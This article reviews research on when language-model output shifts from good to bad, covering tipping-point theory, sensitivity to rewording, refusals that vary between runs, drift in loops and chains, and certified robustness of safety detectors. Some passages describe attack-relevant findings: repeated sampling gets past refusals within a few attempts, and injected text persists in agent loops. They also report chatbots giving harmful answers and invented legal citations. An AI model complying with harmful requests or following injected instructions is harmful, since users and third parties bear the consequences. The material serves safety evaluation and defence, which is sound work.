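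Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, use an example with the vectors A = (0.4, −0.3) for the prompt, B = (0.8, 0) for good output and D = (0.9, 0.5) for bad output. These give A·B = 0.32, A·D = 0.21, B·B = 0.64 and B·D = 0.72. The prompt contributes 0.11 × exp(0.32) = 0.1515 in favour of good output, and each good output contributes 0.08 × exp(0.64) = 0.1517 in favour of bad. The ratio of the first contribution to the second is 0.998, which rounds up to 1, so the model writes one good output and then a bad one. Each bad output favours more bad output, because D·D (1.06) is greater than D·B (0.72).

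Johnson and Huo describe the turn as attention "spreading so thin it suddenly snaps", but only the greedy choice changes suddenly in the calculation. After the one good output, c·D exceeds c·B by only 0.00007. If the model sampled between B and D at a temperature of 1, with these dot products as logits, the probability of D would rise from 47% before the good output to 50% after it, and would never exceed 58%, even after a long run of bad output. Real models have much longer vectors and can have stronger preferences, but in this report's terms the turn is a tie between two options rather than a bifurcation.

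### Small changes in the vectors

The example is close to a boundary, so it also shows how sensitive n* can be. Only the first coordinate of D varies in the table.

| D | Formula before rounding | Good outputs before the turn |
|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.5) | No finite value | The turn never comes |
| (0.81, 0.5) | 13.3 | 14 |
| (0.85, 0.5) | 2.4 | 3 |
| (0.90, 0.5) | 0.998 | 1 |
| (1.20, 0.5) | Negative | 0 |

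Raising the second coordinate of D from 0.500 to 0.501 changes n* from 1 to 2. Using GPT-2's scaling, which divides the dot products inside the exponentials by 8, has the same effect. An earlier example in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) uses vectors that differ from these by at most 0.034 in any coordinate, and it gives n* = 3. Forecasting the exact moment of a turn near a boundary between two values of n* would require knowing the vectors very precisely.

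A delayed turn also requires D to be longer than B. If they had equal length, B·D could never exceed B·B, and a model that started with good output would never turn to bad output. In the example, D has length 1.03 and B has length 0.8. The formula therefore depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their meaning, and real transformers rescale activations at many points.

The formula also predicts that other content in the prompt will bring the turn forward if it favours D and delay it if it favours B. In their first paper, Johnson and Huo concluded that saying "please" to a chatbot makes practically no difference, because polite words should be almost perpendicular to both B and D. That conclusion follows from the formula if the assumption is right, but they did not measure the vectors of polite words.

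### Adding layers

Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extend the theory to any number of layers. At every layer, the vector at each position is still a mixture of A and B. If f is the share of A at the latest position, bad output wins once f falls below

f* = B·(D − B) / [(A − B)·(B − D)]

In the worked example, this threshold is 0.08/0.19, or 42.1%. The single head reaches it after one good output, when the prompt's share is 42.07%.

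Each layer in the new theory adds its weighted average to the existing vector instead of replacing it. Earlier positions contain more of the prompt than the latest one does, so each further round of averaging brings some of the prompt back, which tends to delay the turn. With the example's vectors, the prompt's share after one good output is 21% with one layer, 33% with two and 35% with three, and it hardly changes with more layers. It stays below 42.1%, so in this example the turn comes after one good output regardless of the number of layers.

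These formulas describe a much simplified transformer. It has only one attention head per layer, and identity matrices replace the learned matrices that determine what a head compares and passes on. It also omits positional encoding, which supplies information about word order; layer normalisation, which rescales the activations; and the feed-forward networks between the attention operations.

The parts the theory omits matter for its predictions. According to Huo and Johnson, extra layers soon stop delaying the turn if attention concentrates on a few positions, but delay it without limit if attention spreads evenly. On 360 prompts, GPT-2's attention became concentrated in the deeper layers, but it stayed spread out when they removed only the feed-forward networks.

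Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, show that a version of GPT-2 with attention alone can still switch to repeating a phrase, so attention is sufficient for one kind of turn. They also ran a full transformer block with 50 sets of random weights and found that the turn came only about one step later than with attention alone. But the attention matrices in that test were the simplified ones plus very small random numbers, so the test provides little evidence about trained weights.

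*Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) also argues that real layers amplify the competition between good and bad. It reports that the dot-product gaps grew by up to 617 times between the first and the second-to-last layer. In Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, they grew by 327 to 405 times for contested questions and 25 times for "What is the capital of France?" These numbers are hard to interpret because dot products grow whenever activations get longer, and a gap that starts near zero can grow by a large factor without becoming large enough to decide the output.

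### Tests on small models

The February 2026 tests used six models with 124 to 410 million parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. Each model answered three loaded questions, "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?" For each question, Johnson and Huo chose six good phrases, such as "The Earth is round", and six bad ones, such as "The Earth is flat". They averaged each group's activations at the second-to-last layer to get B and D. They then let the model write one token and averaged the activations for the question plus that token. If this average had a larger dot product with D than with B, they predicted an immediate turn. Otherwise they used the formula.

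Johnson and Huo scored only whether the turn was immediate or delayed, and the prediction was right in 16 of the 18 cases. Always predicting an immediate turn would have been right in 13. A rule with a true accuracy of 13/18 would get at least 16 right about 9% of the time, so the advantage of three cases is weak evidence. They report a much smaller p-value of 0.0003, but they excluded two cases near the boundary and compared the result, 15 correct predictions out of 16, with tossing a coin.

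The definition of an observed turn is a bigger problem. The token-level measure records a turn when the average activation of the text so far has at least as large a dot product with D as with B, whether or not the text has become false or harmful. For the first generated token, this is the same comparison that produces the prediction of an immediate turn, so prediction and observation should agree almost automatically. There were two errors, so the calculations must differ somewhere. Still, only the five cases without an immediate turn could test the formula, and they tested it only as a yes-or-no prediction of delay. How well it predicts the number of good outputs remains largely unknown.

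As a separate check based on the meaning of the text, Johnson and Huo had Claude, Anthropic's language model, classify 704 generated sentences as good or bad, and human labels agreed with Claude's. The activation measure and the sentence labels agreed on whether bad output occurred in 16 of 18 cases. Both disagreements involved negation, where the activations for "The Earth is not flat" resembled those for "The Earth is flat". In the published plot, these two outputs seem to be the only ones without a bad sentence. If so, calling every output bad would have agreed with the labels just as often. "Bad" also included off-topic and repetitive sentences, which small models without chat training produce easily.

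The choice of phrases adds further uncertainty. When Johnson and Huo resampled the six phrases in each group, the confidence interval for the gap included zero for many combinations of model and question. They rely instead on the gap having the same sign in all six models for the flat-Earth and vaccine questions. But every model received the same phrases, so an unlucky choice could affect all six in the same way.

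Shared wording may explain some of the successes. "Is the Earth flat?" has more words in common with "The Earth is flat" than with "The Earth is round", and all three loaded questions mention the bad answer. Johnson and Huo partly address this by showing that first-layer activations give wrong predictions and that, in Pythia-12B, the gap slightly favours the good answer in the earliest layers. The raw word vectors alone therefore do not produce the result. Activations in deeper layers could still reflect the topic or wording rather than agreement with the claim, as the errors on negation suggest. Asking "Is the Earth round?" with the same B and D would help separate these explanations.

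The July 2026 paper reports 19 correct predictions out of 21, for models with up to 12 billion parameters. The increase in scale comes only from Pythia-12B, which answered the same three questions as the six small models that supplied the other 18 cases. The totals imply that the formula was right on all three Pythia-12B cases. Huo and Johnson caution that the classes are imbalanced and the cases are not independent. A stronger test would use hundreds of questions and a chat-trained model with open weights, have people judge when the text turns bad, and include as many delayed turns as immediate ones.

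### Does the mechanism extend to deployed chatbots?

The evidence for commercial chatbots comes from their outputs. In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 60 high-risk prompts to ChatGPT-4o 20 times each and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful. Johnson and Huo match four patterns in the results to parts of their formula: harm rates differed by topic, small changes in context got past refusals, severity escalated, and repeated prompts gave mixed results. They acknowledge that nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the model's activations, but argue that these patterns are not generic properties of language models.

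That argument is weak because other explanations predict the same patterns. In the belief model, the switching point also depends on the topic and the context, and bad examples make further bad answers more likely. Random sampling gives mixed results near any such threshold.

Johnson and Huo also calculated the gap for eight case-study prompts from the report, using Pythia-12B in place of ChatGPT. The gap had the predicted sign for all eight. But the report was about harmful answers, so a rule that always predicted harm would presumably have been right every time too.

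In a second report, the same campaign group tested ten chatbots on conversations about planning violence. The rate of harmful answers ranged from 31% for Claude to 100% for Perplexity. Johnson and Huo's explanation is that safety training moves the good and bad vectors but cannot remove the competition between them. This may be true, but the wide range suggests that training and product design matter a great deal. Also, no one can use the formula to predict a chatbot's rate without access to its activations.

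Johnson and Huo's largest dataset, a Stanford collection of chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm, includes 207,443 chatbot messages suitable for the analysis. A chatbot message was more likely to be harmful if a larger share of the earlier conversation had been harmful (odds ratio 4.7) or if the user's previous message was harmful (2.7). The length of the conversation made no clear difference (1.04). Johnson and Huo say these results confirm a prediction they published eleven months before the data. However, the main text of their April 2025 paper discusses a single response and does not compare these three factors.

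They argue that three rival explanations fail. If long conversations wore down a model's safeguards, length should matter, and if only the latest message counted, it should have the largest odds ratio. A tendency to stay on one topic should make the two larger odds ratios about equal. The last argument is doubtful because the size of an odds ratio depends on the units of its variable, and a share of a conversation and a single message are measured in different units. A person with a persistent delusion could also produce harmful messages throughout a conversation, whatever happens inside the model.

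The analysis shows that harmful content tends to persist, but it does not test the theory's most distinctive claim, that good outputs can themselves bring on a bad one. Johnson and Huo acknowledge that the regression tests a behavioural consequence of the theory and not the geometry inside a model.

### An outside test

No independent test of n* seems to have been published. The closest is *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention* (Bhattacharjee and Lee, 2025), which examines the underlying description, from *Capturing AI's Attention* (2025), of tokens as interacting spins, like the tiny magnets in a solid. For 20 factual prompts, Bhattacharjee and Lee used GPT-2's learned matrices to calculate how strongly each of its 144 attention heads favoured a right answer over a wrong one. They then compared the results with the whole model's preference.

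The strongest correlation for any head was about −0.70, so that head tended to push against the model's final preference. If the heads were independent, chance alone would produce a correlation this strong among 144 heads in roughly one study in ten. On the one prompt tested, removing that head changed the logit gap between the right and wrong answers only from −0.85 to −0.88, while removing a head with a low correlation changed it to −1.72.

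Bhattacharjee and Lee see their results as strong support for the spin picture. They also conclude that the model's decision comes from many heads working with and against one another, which makes it harder to justify replacing a whole model with a single effective head. Johnson and Huo accept that using a single head is a drastic simplification and compare it to a paper plane, which cannot capture all the details of modern aviation. The comparison is reasonable for explaining an idea, but forecasting when a particular chatbot will fail requires evidence that the simplification preserves the timing.

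### Foreseeable harm

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026), which Johnson and Huo co-wrote, argues that invented legal citations are a "foreseeable engineering risk" rather than a random glitch. It applies the one-head model to *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief that cited six non-existent court opinions produced by ChatGPT. A, B and D keep their values from the worked example but now stand for undisputed facts, correct law and invented citations. A fourth vector, C = (−0.2, −0.2), stands for an unsettled legal question.

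For the prompt ACCA, the model repeats facts twice, gives correct law six times and then invents a case. Restrepo and colleagues blame the unsettled question (C), which they call the main destabilising element. But by their own numbers, C favours correct law (B) over an invented case (D), since C·B is −0.16 and C·D is −0.28. If both C's are left out of the prompt, the invented case comes after two correct outputs instead of six. The February 2026 paper uses the same C as its example of content that delays the turn. This calculation does not show that chatbots invent more citations on obscure questions, though they may well do so.

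The legal conclusion is better supported than the calculation. Restrepo and colleagues acknowledge that courts can already punish lawyers for unchecked citations without a theory of tipping points. Well-known cases and professional guidance make citation errors foreseeable, even though no lawyer can calculate when a commercial chatbot will make one.

In *Understanding AI Hallucinations* (Above the Law, 2026), the lawyer Stephen Embry accepts the argument about foreseeability because it fits his experience, but says he cannot vouch for the mathematics. He suggests that lawyers could check well-known material less thoroughly than novel points. Restrepo and colleagues recommend checking every citation, because a long run of correct text can make a reader less careful just before an error. Their advice is safer and does not depend on the formula.

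## Reworded and repeated prompts

Any user can reword a prompt or send it again, and either can change the answer. In an early test, *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024), researchers at the University of Southern California had ChatGPT label examples from 11 classification tasks, such as detecting sarcasm. Adding one space at the start of the prompt changed more than 500 labels, VentureBeat reported. Most small edits left accuracy about the same, so they must have corrected roughly as many labels as they made wrong. The researchers suspected that the labels changed on examples that human annotators also disagreed about, but this only partly explained the changes.

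Some of the 500 changes may have come from rounding rather than from the space, so a test of wording needs to run the same prompt several times as a control.

### Newer models

Tests on newer models mostly reword whole sentences. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for verdicts on ten moral scenarios, each in two wordings. Every model answered with and without step-by-step reasoning. The verdict was the same for both wordings in 94 of the 100 comparisons, and no model changed more than one of its ten verdicts in either mode. With ten scenarios, each model's rate of changed verdicts has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

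*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 prompts with reworded versions on four models. In one prompt, the model has to choose whether to bring a dog or an unframed watercolour out of the rain first. Rewording caused no statistically reliable shift in how often the models put the living subject first. This is good evidence about averages but weaker evidence about single answers, since switches in opposite directions would cancel out.

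*Position* (2026), which argues that developers should train models for consistency, is more pessimistic. It claims that state-of-the-art models often fail to give equivalent answers to equivalent prompts, but it bases this claim on studies from 2023 and 2024.

Small additions that restrict the style of an answer seem to do more damage. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports that such restrictions made the answers of seven instruction-tuned models 14% to 48% less comprehensive. Everyday requirements such as a corporate tone had similar effects. Base models showed only small and inconsistent losses. The instruction-tuned models still had the missing knowledge, since working in two passes recovered 59% to 96% of the loss. Their internal representations also helped to predict the collapse, with an R² between 0.51 and 0.94. But these additions change the request, so they do not show that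 models react badly to rewording alone.

Faulty rewordings can also make a model look more sensitive than it is. In *FormInv*, a study of mathematical benchmarks, 47% of one type of automatically generated paraphrase changed the original meaning. In an existing benchmark, 4 of 129 groups of problems contained such errors, and removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

### A lost format is not a wrong answer

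A program that reads a model's output may expect a single word, such as "positive". *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse* (Liu and Meng, 2026) tested five compact models from 2025 on 150 queries, with five rewordings of each. Even at temperature 0, a rewording that kept the content could make a model answer in conversational prose instead of a bare label. On tasks that called for a fixed label, only about 22% of the answers to reworded prompts still contained the correct one. The type of task predicted this loss better than the choice of model.

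Liu and Meng say the other 78% drifted out of the set of permitted answers. The two shares add up to 100%, with no separate share for answers that gave a permitted but wrong label, so the 78% may include some of those. If the models sometimes failed to answer the original prompts with just a label, rewording can't account for all of the loss.

Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) measured format and answer separately in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*. They asked eight open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and return the result in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. They wrote a prompt and three rewordings with the same requirements, and ran each version three times at a temperature of 0.2. For four of the models, the table shows how often the output contained valid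 JSON and how often a reworded prompt led to the same category as the original.

| Model | Valid JSON, original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | Same category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 31% | 98% | 31% | 94–95% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95% | 15% | 28% | 96% | 83–94% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 96% | 98% | 97% | 91–93% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 90–96% |

Qwen2.5-7B gave invalid JSON in most of its answers to two of the rewordings, but it rarely chose a different category. In one example, it left out the square brackets around a list. A human reader would barely notice, but a program that requires valid JSON would reject the whole answer. Random variation cannot explain the drop in valid answers, because the original prompt produced valid JSON in all three runs for 98% of the news items.

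None of the rewordings was bad for every model. Rewording 3 was harmless for Llama-3-8B but disastrous for Qwen2.5-7B, and the reverse was true of rewording 2. A developer who moves a working prompt to another model therefore has to test it again. Running the original prompt three times helps distinguish the effects of rewording from ordinary instability. Olmo-3-7B often gave a different category after rewording, but even with the original prompt, it gave the same category in all three runs for only 34% of the items.

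### Why prompts with the same meaning drift apart

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain these effects with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point by a straight line. Let h₀ and h₁ be the activations that two prompts with the same meaning produce at one layer, and let p be the probability of the correct next token. For small differences,

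log p(h₁) − log p(h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

where g is the gradient, the list of rates at which log p changes with each number in h₀. A dot product can never exceed the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so approximately

|log p(h₁) − log p(h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If the network moved the two prompts close together, the right-hand side would be small and the two predictions would have to agree. Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each of several datasets. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank, but the product still rose. In an image classifier that they trained for comparison, pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the network. Liu and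 Chu conclude that language models do not cluster prompts by meaning and so have to learn each wording separately.

Liu and Chu scaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1 before measuring distances but used the language models' activations at full length, so the two results are not directly comparable. Activations usually get longer from layer to layer, so two prompts can move apart in absolute distance while the angle between them stays the same or shrinks. Repeating the measurement with scaled vectors, and with pairs of unrelated prompts as a baseline, would show whether prompts with similar meanings really fail to move closer together.

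A large bound also doesn't guarantee a large change, because the prediction changes only to the extent that h₁ − h₀ points along the gradient. For a random direction in 3,000 dimensions, the actual change is typically about 2% of the bound. This could reconcile the result with the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found, since two prompts can be far apart and still lie in the same stable region.

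Liu and Chu also tested the distance directly by replacing one prompt's activation with the other's. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log p was 2.49 without the replacement, so the probability of the correct answer differed by a factor of about 12. The difference in log p fell to 1.66 when they replaced the activation a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 at halfway and 0.73 at three quarters. This confirms that the difference passes through these activations, but some reduction is almost inevitable, because replacing the activation just before the output would make the two predictions identical in any model. Testing equally large changes in other directions, like the controls in the Meltdown experiments, would show whether distance itself matters.

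Differences in answer format may account for part of the measured sensitivity. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:" or ask for a single letter, while others only pose the question and list the options. A model may respond to the second kind with a sentence, which lowers the probability of the correct letter as the next token even if the sentence would go on to name the right option. This would also help explain why, in most of the models, the template affected next-token scores more than the question did.

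In most of their comparisons, typing errors moved the activations furthest, followed by changes in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then synonyms. Typing errors often break a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens.

### Refusals that vary between runs

Sometimes a model refuses a prompt in one run and helps with it in the next. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each answer as a refusal, compliance or partial help. The table shows the share of requests whose five answers at one temperature did not all get the same label.

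| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

At temperature 0 the seed should make no difference, so the changes must come from rounding or from the judge, which ran at temperature 1. Larsen looked for requests to which a model had given the same text five times. The judge gave mixed labels to only one of Llama's 643 such requests, but to nine of Qwen 2.5's 154. At least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 changes at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge. If the judge was equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it would account for about 51 of the 81.

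Using three labels also makes the models look less stable than simply counting failures would. Over all 20 runs, an average of 24.9% of requests got more than one label. This falls to 11.4% if partial help counts as refusal, so fewer than half of the unstable requests moved in or out of full compliance. The labels varied most where the rules are unclear. For 89% of the requests about copyrighted text, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of those about self-harm.

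These models are small and date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current chatbots. But any model that samples its answers can refuse a request in one test and fulfil it in the next.

### How many runs a safety test needs

Larsen recommends one run per request at temperature 0 and three or more at higher temperatures, because that is usually enough to find the most common label. But the most common label is a poor measure of risk, because it is still "refuse" when a model complies with a dangerous request one time in ten.

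If a model refuses a request with probability q, it refuses in all n independent runs with probability qⁿ. At q = 0.9, a test that checks for refusal passes 90% of the time when run once, but passes five times in a row only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

| True failure rate | Chance that five runs all pass | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
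| 0.1% | 99.5% | 2,995 |

The same calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate p after n runs without a failure. With 95% confidence, p is below the value that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is approximately 3/n. Three hundred runs without a failure therefore put the failure rate below about 1%. That may still be too high, since a user who sends a request with a 1% failure rate 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. In Larsen's data, 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model led to full compliance at least once in 20 runs. In the median case among these, an attacker would need only two attempts on average.

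The limit of 3/n holds only for independent runs under the conditions of the test. With fully deterministic software at temperature 0, all 300 runs would be identical and count as one. If the judge misses half of the failures, 300 clean runs only put the true rate below about 2%.

If a tester instead draws 300 different requests at random from real traffic, runs each once, and sees no failures, the result limits how high the average failure rate over that traffic is likely to be. A few requests could still fail every time. If one request in 1,000 always fails, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of missing all such requests.

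Comparing two wordings takes many runs too. Suppose a model refuses both versions of a request 90% of the time. If a tester runs each version once, the outcomes will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even though the rewording has no effect. To reliably detect a drop in the refusal rate from 90% to 80%, the tester needs about 200 runs of each version.

### Small changes in a chain of model calls

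Many products pass a request through several model calls. One call may rewrite the question and another choose documents to search for, before a planner decides on the next step and a composer writes the answer. Nilayam and Nayak (2026), in *QUIVER*, measured how differences spread through two such commercial systems. They compared repeated runs on the same input and scored the difference in each step's output on a suitable scale, for example 0 or 1 for a category and the difference in meaning for a text. The sensitivity σ of one step to another is the average of

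(difference in the later output) / (difference in the earlier output)

Differences grow on average when σ is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. Unlike a Lipschitz constant, which is a maximum, σ is an average. The values roughly multiply along a chain. In one system, the product of the values between the rewritten question and the final answer was 0.36, close to the directly measured ratio of 0.37, so differences shrank to about a third of their original size.

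The average ratio, σ, can hide large differences between cases. Between the rewritten question and the document search, σ was 1.13 but the median ratio was 0.65. Most differences shrank, but in a minority of cases a single different word in the query brought up different documents. In the other system, Nilayam and Nayak report roughly threefold amplification from one of the initial models to the final answer, even though the average difference between runs was 0.18 at both points. An average of ratios gives great weight to pairs of runs that start almost identical, so it can be large even if typical differences do not grow.

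A chain can also change abruptly when a step decides what happens next. At temperature 0 and a fixed seed, two runs of the first system on the same input still took different routes in 12.9% of cases. The rate rose to 37.5% when Nilayam and Nayak used other versions of the instructions for rewriting the question. They see this as proof that early changes cause different routes. The size of the increase is less certain, because the tests with replaced instructions used 115 inputs chosen because they were near a boundary.

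They put the threshold for a change of route at a difference of about 0.25 in the rewritten question. They treat this as an upper limit because most of their replacements caused differences of about 0.7, with little data below 0.4. Even that limit seems uncertain, because runs sometimes take different routes when the rewritten question is identical. Finding no such case below 0.25 therefore suggests that very few runs fell in that range.

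In a typical case near the boundary, the rewritten question differed by about 0.23 and the retrieved documents by 0.37, but the planner's output differed by only 0.01. That difference included one changed category, which sent the run down another route. A monitor that tracked only the size of the difference would have recorded a drop to almost zero just before the jump. A public question-answering chain with no branches has only one route, so none of 1,500 pairs of runs changed route. The answers still varied, but the final steps removed most of the earlier differences.

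### Brief and lasting deviations in loops

When a model runs in a loop, its output becomes part of its next input, so a small disturbance can grow or fade at each step. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) ran GPT-4o mini, an older small model, for 30 steps at a time and inserted text at one step. Kaplanski then clustered the texts by meaning and checked whether a disturbed run ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed run with the same prompt.

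When the loop added each output to a growing transcript, about 40 tokens of well-chosen text were enough for half the pairs to end in different clusters. But two undisturbed runs also ended in different clusters about 35% of the time because of random sampling. At 400 tokens, the largest amount in this test, the inserted text added only about 32 percentage points to that baseline.

A run can end in a different cluster without the insertion having moved it there, so Kaplanski also counted the runs that changed cluster straight after the insertion and had not returned by the end. This count depended on how much of the transcript the loop kept.

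| Outcome at the end of the run | Loop keeps the last 12,000 characters | Loop keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the original cluster | 36% after 400 tokens | About 50% after 400 tokens, 75–80% after 1,500 |
| Still in the cluster it entered after the insertion | About 16% after 5 to 400 tokens | About 50% after 1,500 tokens |

With limited memory, the inserted text had usually dropped out of the transcript before the end. The 36% is weak evidence of a lasting effect because it is close to the 35% by which undisturbed runs differ, although the two figures measure different things. A better baseline would be how often undisturbed runs leave their own cluster over the same number of steps.

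With full memory, the inserted text remains in the input at every later step, so its continued influence could sustain a deviation even if the loop has not crossed into another basin. Deleting the text after a few steps and letting the loop continue would test this. Large insertions also had less effect when they repeated the same content, with 54% to 58% of runs staying outside their original cluster, compared with 74% to 79% when the content varied.

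Almost all loops that replace the whole text at every step switched, because the inserted text became the loop's next state in those tests and made a switch inevitable. This made these loops look far more fragile than the others. When Kaplanski showed the model the inserted text for one step without storing it, only 12% to 32% switched.

This matters for tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads. A test that checks only the next reply cannot show whether the agent later recovers. Checking only the final state can miss a brief deviation that did harm, such as a single step in which the agent sent an email or deleted a file.

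## What can be guaranteed near a safety boundary

PowerRemap repaired most of the broken surfaces that Plattner and colleagues found, but there is no proof that it will repair a new one. Other methods come with a proof that the verdict on an input stays the same as long as the input changes by less than a stated amount. The proof is called a certificate, and the amount is its radius.

### Margins

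Suppose a system treats an input as safe when its score f is below a threshold τ, and f has Lipschitz constant L. The margin g is the distance between the score and the threshold. Changing the input by a distance d changes the score by at most L · d, so no change smaller than g/L can alter whether the system treats the input as safe. With a margin of 0.2 and L = 4, this guarantee covers all changes smaller than 0.05.

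If a classifier instead picks the highest of several scores, the top score can fall while the runner-up rises. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the radius for ordinary Euclidean distance is then g/(√2 · L), where g is the gap between the top two scores. They stress that a certificate guarantees only stability, so a confidently wrong classifier stays wrong throughout the radius. The radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, which may be much further away.

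The method works best for images. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained image classifiers with up to two billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 1. One model classified 57.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and 41.2% correctly with a certified radius of at least 36/255. That radius is tiny, equal to changing one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 levels. Another model, trained for a radius of 1, classified 41.0% correctly, and 22.4% correctly with a certificate at that radius.

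Enforcing a small Lipschitz bound reduces accuracy much more in language models. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained a 145-million-parameter transformer with a bound of 10. It predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. A margin of 1 would then certify only changes smaller than about 10⁻²⁶⁴. The model is probably far less sensitive than this bound allows, but a certificate can rely only on a proven bound. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image models.

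A certificate for text also needs a suitable measure of distance. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* describes LipsLev, a convolutional text classifier whose Lipschitz constant is 1 when distance is the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced, so its margins translate directly into a number of edits. *WARP* (2026), a method for correcting a transformer's mistakes, certifies a radius around an activation inside the network. Changing one word of the input moves that activation by an unknown distance, so the radius does not translate into a limit on edits to the text.

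### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing avoids the need to know L. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes a majority vote. The certificate applies to the vote and not to the original classifier. Let p_A be the share of noisy copies that the classifier puts in the leading class, p_B the share in the runner-up class and σ the standard deviation of Gaussian noise. The radius is

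(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5, a vote of 90 to 10 gives a radius of 0.64, and a vote of 55 to 45 gives 0.06.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that could have produced the observed vote. Moving the input by d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The leading class loses most if its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. As Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derive, its share after the move is then

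Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

By the same argument, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). Setting the two equal and solving for d gives the radius.

Nobody knows p_A exactly, so the certificate has to use a lower confidence limit from a sample. If all 1,000 sampled copies agree, p_A is above 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.23, the largest possible for that sample size. Using 100,000 copies takes a hundred times as much computation and raises the largest possible radius by about half, to 1.91.

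*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that randomized smoothing usually requires tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, which is impractical for large models. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), Lin, Mazumder and colleagues cut the computation per image by nearly a factor of ten by replacing most of the sampling with a calculation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes a substitute that imitates the full certificate with less computation. This substitute limits the rate of false approvals on average, so any particular approved input may still be unstable.

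### Certificates for language models

Chen and colleagues certified a safety detector, a language model instructed to judge whether a prompt is harmful. They make noisy copies of the prompt by masking each token with probability β, or replacing it with a random one. They treat the prompt as harmful if the share of copies that the detector flags exceeds a threshold τ.

The calculation for masking is short. Suppose someone changes d tokens of a harmful prompt. With probability β^d, the noise masks all d of them, and the copy is then identical to one made from the original prompt. In the worst case, the detector misses every other copy. If it flagged a share p_A of copies of the original, it must still flag at least

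p_A − (1 − β^d)

of the copies of the changed prompt. For β = 0.1, the value in their main test, the table shows what remains even if the detector flags every copy of the original.

| Tokens changed | Share of copies certain to be flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% |

Chen and colleagues set the threshold τ at 0.0046% because a majority vote could not certify a single changed token. At this threshold, the system treats a prompt as harmful if the detector flags more than about one copy in 22,000. On 50 harmful requests, a GPT-4o detector had an average certified radius of 2.00 tokens with masking and 2.02 with random replacement. Raising the threshold to 10% or 50% reduced the average radius for six sample configurations to zero.

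A threshold this low could cause many false alarms. Chen and colleagues chose it using harmless prompts but did not measure the false-alarm rate on a separate set. The method also takes a lot of computation. They used a million noisy copies per prompt, and a live system would need tens of thousands just to tell whether the flagged share was above 0.0046%.

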